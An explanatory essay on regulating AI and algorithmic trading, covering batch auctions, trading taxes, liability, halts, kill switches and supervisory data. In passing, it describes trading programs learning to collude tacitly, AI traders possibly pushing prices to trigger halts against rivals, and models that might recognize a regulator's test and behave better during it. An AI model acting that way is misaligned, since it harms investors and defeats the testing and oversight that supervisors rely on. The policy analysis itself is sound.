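Suppose an employer receives 30 applications and spends five minutes on each, or two and a half hours in total. Then agents make applying almost effortless, and 600 arrive. Reading them all would take 50 hours, so the employer reads 30 at random. The best applicant's chance of being read falls from certain to one in twenty. A cover letter also no longer shows that the applicant wanted the job enough to spend an hour writing it. Hadfield and Koh leave open whether such congestion could cancel the savings from easier search.

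The employer could use an agent to read the applications, which would cut the 50 hours to minutes. But the restaurant experiment suggests that this may not restore good choices, since the assistants there also did worse with longer lists. Depending on the model and the market, they also accepted the first proposal they received 60 to 100 per cent of the time and hardly ever the third. This habit would do more harm when there are many offers. It is harmless if the proposals are equally good, but otherwise the customer can miss a better one that arrives later, and businesses learn that they gain more by answering slightly faster than by cooking a better meal.

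## Which rules reward useful trading and discourage the rest?

Customers reward businesses for speed when their agents take the first offer they receive, and exchanges do the same when they handle messages in order of arrival. Regulators and exchanges can change what they reward, but harmful trading often looks much like useful trading, so a rule against harmful trading usually makes useful trading more expensive too.

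### Replacing the race with an auction

Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges run frequent batch auctions instead of handling messages one at a time. In each auction, the exchange collects all the orders and cancellations that arrive within a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then makes all the trades at a single price.

Suppose a dealer is offering 1,000 shares at 100.01 when public news raises their value to 100.10, and the dealer is too slow to withdraw the offer. On an ordinary exchange, the fastest firm buys all the shares and makes 90 dollars. In an auction, the exchange might receive these orders within the same interval.

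| Order | Shares | Price limit |
|---|---|---|
| Dealer sells | 1,000 | At least 100.01 |
| Investor buys | 200 | At most 100.15 |
| Fast firm A buys | 1,000 | At most 100.09 |
| Fast firm B buys | 1,000 | At most 100.08 |

The highest price at which all 1,000 shares can be sold is 100.09. At that price, the investor gets 200 shares and firm A gets 800. Firm A makes 8 dollars, and the dealer loses 10 dollars instead of 90. Firm A gets shares ahead of firm B because it offered a better price, even if firm B's order arrived first. If the dealer's cancellation arrives before the interval ends, the dealer loses nothing.

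Speed still helps when news breaks just before the end of an interval. But a 10-microsecond lead over rivals helps in only about one in 10,000 cases, so a faster cable is hardly worth buying. The auction still rewards analysis. If firm A alone had understood the news, it could have bid 100.02 and made 64 dollars.

An average wait of a twentieth of a second hardly matters to a pension fund. It matters more to market makers, because they often hedge in another market. A market maker that offers shares in an auction doesn't know whether it has sold them until the auction ends, and by then the futures price may have moved. It would probably charge a little more to cover that risk.

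Evidence from real exchanges mostly concerns much slower auctions. Taiwan's stock exchange held an auction every five seconds until 23 March 2020, when it switched to continuous trading. The switch came during the Covid panic, so comparing the weeks before and after it would be weak evidence about auctions. On the Tel Aviv exchange, some shares moved from a single daily auction to an auction followed by continuous trading. Yakov Amihud, Haim Mendelson and Beni Lauterbach found that their prices rose by about 5.5 per cent relative to the market. Investors evidently valued being able to trade during the day, but that doesn't mean they would mind waiting a tenth of a second.

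Exchanges have little reason to try very fast auctions on their own. Budish, Robin Lee and John Shim point out that exchanges earn money by selling fast connections, which traders would need less if being faster were no longer profitable.

A milder remedy is a speed bump, a short delay that an exchange adds to incoming orders. The American exchange IEX delays orders by 350 microseconds, but it reprices certain standing orders without the delay, so snipers can't reach them first. In 2015 Alpha, an exchange in Toronto, added a random delay of 1 to 3 milliseconds to orders that would trade immediately, while dealers could still cancel their offers without waiting.

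Alpha's delay protected dealers from snipers, but it also protected them from ordinary large investors. A dealer who saw the first part of a large order execute on another exchange could withdraw its offer on Alpha before the rest arrived. Haoming Chen and colleagues found that trading costs rose across the Canadian market, while a Bank of Canada study by Lisa Anderson and colleagues found no market-wide effect. Because the evidence is divided, a delay that applies to only one side of the trade looks risky.

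### Taxing every trade

Some economists and governments have hoped that a small tax on each trade would discourage wasteful trading and leave long-term investors almost unaffected. A tax of 0.2 per cent on a 10,000-dollar purchase is 20 dollars, or about 2 dollars a year for an investor who keeps the shares for ten years. The tax would make most sniping unprofitable, since a sniper makes much less than 20 dollars on such a trade. But market makers also trade often for tiny profits, so the tax would drive them away.

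Governments therefore often exempt market makers. This weakens the tax, because the firms that make markets also race one another, as the six leading firms in London did. France's 0.2 per cent tax on purchases of large French companies' shares, introduced in 2012, exempted market making and applied only to each buyer's net purchases over the day, so a program that ended the day with no shares paid nothing. Jean-Edouard Colliard and Peter Hoffmann found that trading volume and liquidity fell and that longer-term investors came to hold more of the shares. They found no sign that this change in who was trading made the market work better. We can learn little from the French tax about taxing high-frequency traders, since most of them didn't have to pay it.

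Sweden's tax on share trading shows how easily trading can move abroad. Sweden introduced the tax in 1984 and doubled the rate in 1986. Steven Umlauf found that about 60 per cent of trading in the 11 most active Swedish share classes then moved to London. Prices in Stockholm did not become less volatile. Sweden abolished the tax in 1991.

A fee on messages, like the one Canada introduced in 2012, more directly targets programs that keep placing and cancelling orders. But it also makes honest quoting more expensive, and in Canada only the largest orders became cheaper to trade.

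### Holding firms responsible for results

Programs that learn not to compete leave no emails or secret agreements for investigators to find. Brunnermeier suggests that the law could hold firms liable for the outcome and require them to prove their innocence.

It is hard to decide which outcomes should count as evidence of collusion. In the Glosten–Milgrom example, dealers break even by charging 10 cents above the midpoint when 10 of every 100 customers are informed, and 20 cents when 20 are. So a regulator who finds dealers charging 20 cents may have found honest dealers just before a court ruling, when more customers are informed, or colluding dealers on a quiet day.

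Price movements after the trades can help distinguish honest dealers from colluding ones. On average, the price moves 20 cents in the customer's direction after a trade with honest dealers, which leaves them nothing. It moves only 10 cents after a trade with colluding dealers, so they keep the other 10.

But dealers may also earn more because of an innovation that benefits their customers. After the New York Stock Exchange switched to automatic quotes in 2003, liquidity providers in large companies' shares earned more on each trade while their customers paid less. A rule that treated high earnings as proof of collusion would have punished those firms. Regulators could instead treat high earnings as a reason to ask for a dealer's trading program, then test whether the program lowers its prices when a rival does.

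Liability may also change which programs firms choose. In *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall (2024), an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, argues that a manager who picks a complex trading engine over a simpler one is responsible for any harm the difference causes. He considers it safer to use deep learning to find trading signals and then trade on them with conventional, more predictable algorithms, which he understood firms were already doing. Firms that did so would give up some of the benefits of programs that adapt to new conditions, but they could explain what went wrong much more easily.

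Regulators could also require a person to approve important trades. If each approval takes 30 seconds, one person can check 960 orders in eight hours, while a program that sends one order a second sends 28,800. Breeden said in June 2026 that having a human check every action by an agent was unlikely to be realistic. Regulators would therefore have to set a threshold for which trades need approval. Brunnermeier warns that programs will act unchecked if the threshold is too high, and people will approve everything automatically if it is too low. If nobody can understand the program, the person approving its trades is guessing, and can be blamed afterwards despite having no real control.

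### Making it harder to punish a rival

Other rules could make it harder for programs to sustain collusion. Brunnermeier suggests frequent batch auctions, random clearing times and less detailed public data, all of which slow retaliation and make it harder to see which trader stopped colluding.

Hiding past prices had this effect in Dou and colleagues' low-noise market, where programs held back to avoid punishment. It would do little in noisier markets, where programs hold back because they have learned to trade cautiously.

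Less detailed data would also make it harder for a program to spot a pension fund's large order and buy ahead of it, so the fund would keep more of the profit from its research. But the fund also uses detailed data to check whether its broker got a fair price, and market makers use it to update their quotes. Regulators could publish the details after a delay, which would preserve the check on brokers but still leave market makers with less information for updating their quotes.

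Random clearing times would also remove the remaining advantage of speed in a batch auction. If the auction could last anywhere from 80 to 120 milliseconds, nobody could time an order for the final microsecond.

### Requiring different models and different limits

Brunnermeier also proposes requiring firms to use different kinds of trading program, partly because some kinds coordinate more easily than others. The Academy of Social Sciences' *Exploring the impact of AI in the financial sector* describes a talk in which Hall also said that markets would need a mix of trading models to reduce the risk of a crash.

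Hall's 2024 speech gives a reason the market may not produce that mix. Once traders agree on the best way to build a model, nobody has a financial incentive to invest in a different one. Each firm that switches to the best model earns more, but the greater similarity among models harms everyone.

A rule about models could harm some customers, though, by leaving them with worse ones. It might also miss the main problem. Language models' errors overlap, so adding more models does little to cancel them, and in Kohli's simulations varying clients' risk limits helped far more than adding providers. That suggests regulators should focus more on when a model's agents will all sell than on which company made it.

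Different limits also have a drawback. If two clients have the same savings and the same tolerance for risk, but a platform sells one client's shares at a 10 per cent loss and the other's at 20 per cent, at least one of them has a limit that doesn't quite suit them. Clients are more likely to accept different limits if the platform lets them choose from a range and doesn't set the same default for everyone.

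### Pausing the market

Trading halts give people time to work out what is happening. Futures prices began to recover almost immediately after the five-second pause in 2010. Since 2013, shares in large US companies have normally been barred from trading more than 5 per cent away from their average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at that limit for 15 seconds, exchanges pause trading for five minutes. The rule would have prevented investors from selling Accenture shares for one cent in 2010.

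Halts can also stop useful trading. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. Arbitrageurs can't safely keep a fund's price in line with the shares it holds when trading in either might stop.

People may also sell sooner if they expect the market to close, which is known as the magnet effect. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused the market for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and closed it for the day after a 7 per cent fall. On 7 January the market closed after less than half an hour of trading, and regulators suspended the rule that day. Sellers may have feared being locked in, but there was also bad economic news, so this episode doesn't prove that the rule caused the fall.

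Brunnermeier worries that AI traders could learn to exploit halts. An AI trader might push the price to the limit to shut out its rivals, or buy just before a halt because it expects a high price when trading resumes. Regulators could look for traders who repeatedly trade heavily just before halts and profit afterwards, although some of them would just be good at buying during a panic.

### Can anyone switch the machines off?

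A kill switch goes further than a halt because it cancels a program's orders and stops it from trading. Hall argues that trading algorithms need internal loss limits, human oversight and a kill switch. There is a strong case for a switch at each firm. On 1 August 2012, a faulty program at the American trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million. A switch would have protected Knight and the traders reacting to its orders, and other firms could have kept trading.

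Breeden said that the Bank of England's simulations could help explore whether markets as a whole need guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, to limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, went further and called for such a switch before new rules arrive, as Popowicz (2026) reported in September 2026 in *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*. In November, Hall warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity, according to Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*.

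Brunnermeier argues that a market-wide kill switch may be an illusion because algorithms supply most of the liquidity. Suppose there are offers to buy 10,000 shares near the current price, and programs are offering to buy 9,000 of them. If a regulator switches the programs off, a pension fund that needs to sell 5,000 shares finds buyers for only 1,000 near that price. It can sell the other 4,000 only at much lower prices, if at all.

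The switch could also stop market makers halfway through a hedge. A market maker that has just bought 10,000 shares may be about to sell futures to protect itself. If the switch blocks that sale and the share price falls by 2 dollars, the market maker loses 20,000 dollars. Its lenders may then demand more cash, which it may have to raise by selling other assets.

These objections are much weaker if the switch stops only the faulty programs. If ten programs out of a thousand are failing, the other 990 can keep buying and selling. But if hundreds of firms use the same faulty model, switching it off may also remove the buyers. The regulator would also have to know within seconds which programs were using it. Limits on how fast those programs can sell would be less disruptive than a complete stop, and a similar cap softened the worst falls in Kohli's simulations.

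### A separate market for people

Brunnermeier proposes splitting the market into two venues to make a kill switch more credible. One would handle slow, simple orders, and the other would handle fast orders, mostly from AI. If the machines malfunctioned, people could keep trading on the slow venue, and regulators could let essential trading move there. The slow venue would also preserve human trading skills, which might otherwise disappear as people came to rely on AI.

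This protection reduces liquidity on ordinary days, as Brunnermeier acknowledges. In the Grossman and Miller model, ten market makers who split 1,000 shares bear a combined burden of 10 × 100², or 100,000. If the slow venue has only two market makers, their burden is 2 × 500², or 500,000, so they would want a much larger discount to buy the shares. Investors who could choose would probably go to the cheaper venue, and the slow one might not have enough buyers in a crisis. Regulators might have to subsidise the slow venue or require some orders to go there.

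It would also be hard to keep a crash on one venue from reaching the other. In May 2010, arbitrageurs spread the selling from futures in Chicago to shares in New York. If arbitrageurs can trade on both of Brunnermeier's venues, they will carry the next crash across in the same way. If they can't, the same share may have two prices, and people on the slow venue could regularly trade at the wrong one. His proposal is therefore most attractive if we think a long breakdown of AI trading is fairly likely, because it has drawbacks every day but helps only in a breakdown.

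### Capital and testing

Regulators can also try to keep market makers in the market. In the earlier example, ten market makers each held 100 contracts, and when one left, the others had to hold 111 each. If each firm's limit is 110, one departure pushes all the others over. If they have enough capital to hold 150 each, three can leave before the remaining seven, with 143 each, get close to their limits. But investors expect a return on that extra capital, so the market makers would probably charge wider spreads on ordinary days.

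Testing is cheaper, but it may not catch problems that arise only when many programs interact. Hall said in 2024 that firms should test AI trading models extensively against one another and make them follow both the spirit and the letter of the rules (Kitco, 2024). The Bank of England's November *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) also calls for rigorous testing by specialists such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and for strong access controls and monitoring. It adds that regulators should not expect to prevent all disruption, but should make sure the system can contain it and recover.

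Firms may not want to hand their models to rivals for testing. A regulator could run the tests instead, but the results would be less reliable if a model could recognize a test and behave better during it. Brunnermeier would go further and keep every AI model off the market until the supervisor has a more capable one. That would give supervisors an advantage, but it would delay useful tools, perhaps for a long time, since private companies build the best models.

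### What the law already requires

Most of the binding rules predate language-model agents. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's market-access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers that give customers access to an exchange to check orders before they reach it and block those that exceed set credit limits or look like mistakes. Brokers must control these checks themselves. In 2013 the commission fined Knight 12 million dollars in its first case under the rule.

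The rule also covers orders that a customer's AI agent sends through a broker. But its checks apply to only one firm's orders and customers at a time. If 100,000 agents each sell $1,000 of the same stock, every order may pass the checks, even though together they total $100 million.

The European Union's main rules have applied since 2018 under MiFID II. Firms that trade by algorithm must notify their regulator, test their programs, set trading limits, and be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders at once. They must also test whether their systems could handle twice the highest number of messages from the previous six months. Firms that use a market-making strategy must agree with the exchange to quote prices for much of the day, though exceptional conditions such as extreme volatility can suspend this duty. The duty may therefore lapse when investors need it most, but a stricter one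 might discourage firms from making markets.

ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, followed these rules with a supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in 2026. Such briefings guide national regulators but do not create new law.

The EU rules define algorithmic trading as trading in which a program decides things such as the price or timing of an order, with little or no human involvement, so they apply to a firm's language-model agent as much as to a simple program. An investor who reads a chatbot's advice and places the order personally normally falls outside the rules, even if many others receive the same advice.

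The United Kingdom has not yet adopted special rules for trading agents. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) shows that the committee asked the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct, to study agentic AI in payments and financial markets. In summer 2026, the FCA's chief executive said that legislation "will never keep up" but that firms' accountability for outcomes must stay clear, according to Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*. Relying on existing duties lets regulators act quickly, but firms can't always tell in advance what will count as a breach.

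### What supervisors can't see

A regulator can only enforce these rules if it knows enough about who is trading and how. Each rule needs different information.

| Rule | What the supervisor needs to know |
|---|---|
| Order limits at one broker | The orders that broker sends |
| Liability for learned collusion | Which program set each price, and a saved copy of it |
| Different risk limits for different clients | The loss at which each platform's agents sell |
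| A kill switch for one faulty model | Which live orders depend on that model |
| A cap on agents' combined trading | Agents' orders across all brokers |

Regulators already collect some information about trading algorithms. EU firms' trade reports include a code identifying the person or algorithm that made the decision. But that code doesn't show whether the algorithm learned its own strategy, or whether another firm's agent runs on the same language model. In 2015 the CFTC proposed a rule that would have given it easier access to trading firms' source code. Firms objected that their secrets might leak, and the CFTC withdrew the proposal in 2020. For a language model, the source code would explain little without the model's learned parameters, its instructions and the data it read.

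From 18 March 2027, new UK rules will require regulated firms to report which outside suppliers they depend on most. This should help the Bank of England find AI providers that many firms rely on, but the reports won't show which orders came from those providers' models.

Surveys give a rough idea of how much freedom agents have. Business Quarter reports that in an October 2026 survey by the Bank and the FCA, 80 per cent of the firms that completed the full survey used agents to support decisions that people still controlled. Agents could act within set limits at 46 per cent of firms, had conditional autonomy at 22 per cent and had broad autonomy at 2 per cent. These are shares of firms, not of trading, so one very large firm whose agents have broad autonomy could matter more than hundreds of small firms that use agents to support decisions.

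Business Quarter also reports that firms will need to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had. A label on each order could give the exchange and the regulator this information. Robinhood already keeps customers' agents in separate accounts, so it could probably add such a label cheaply. But a dishonest trader could leave the label off, and orders that people place themselves on a chatbot's advice would not have one. Regulators could partly fill that gap by asking AI companies how many users had received similar advice about a share, without asking for names.
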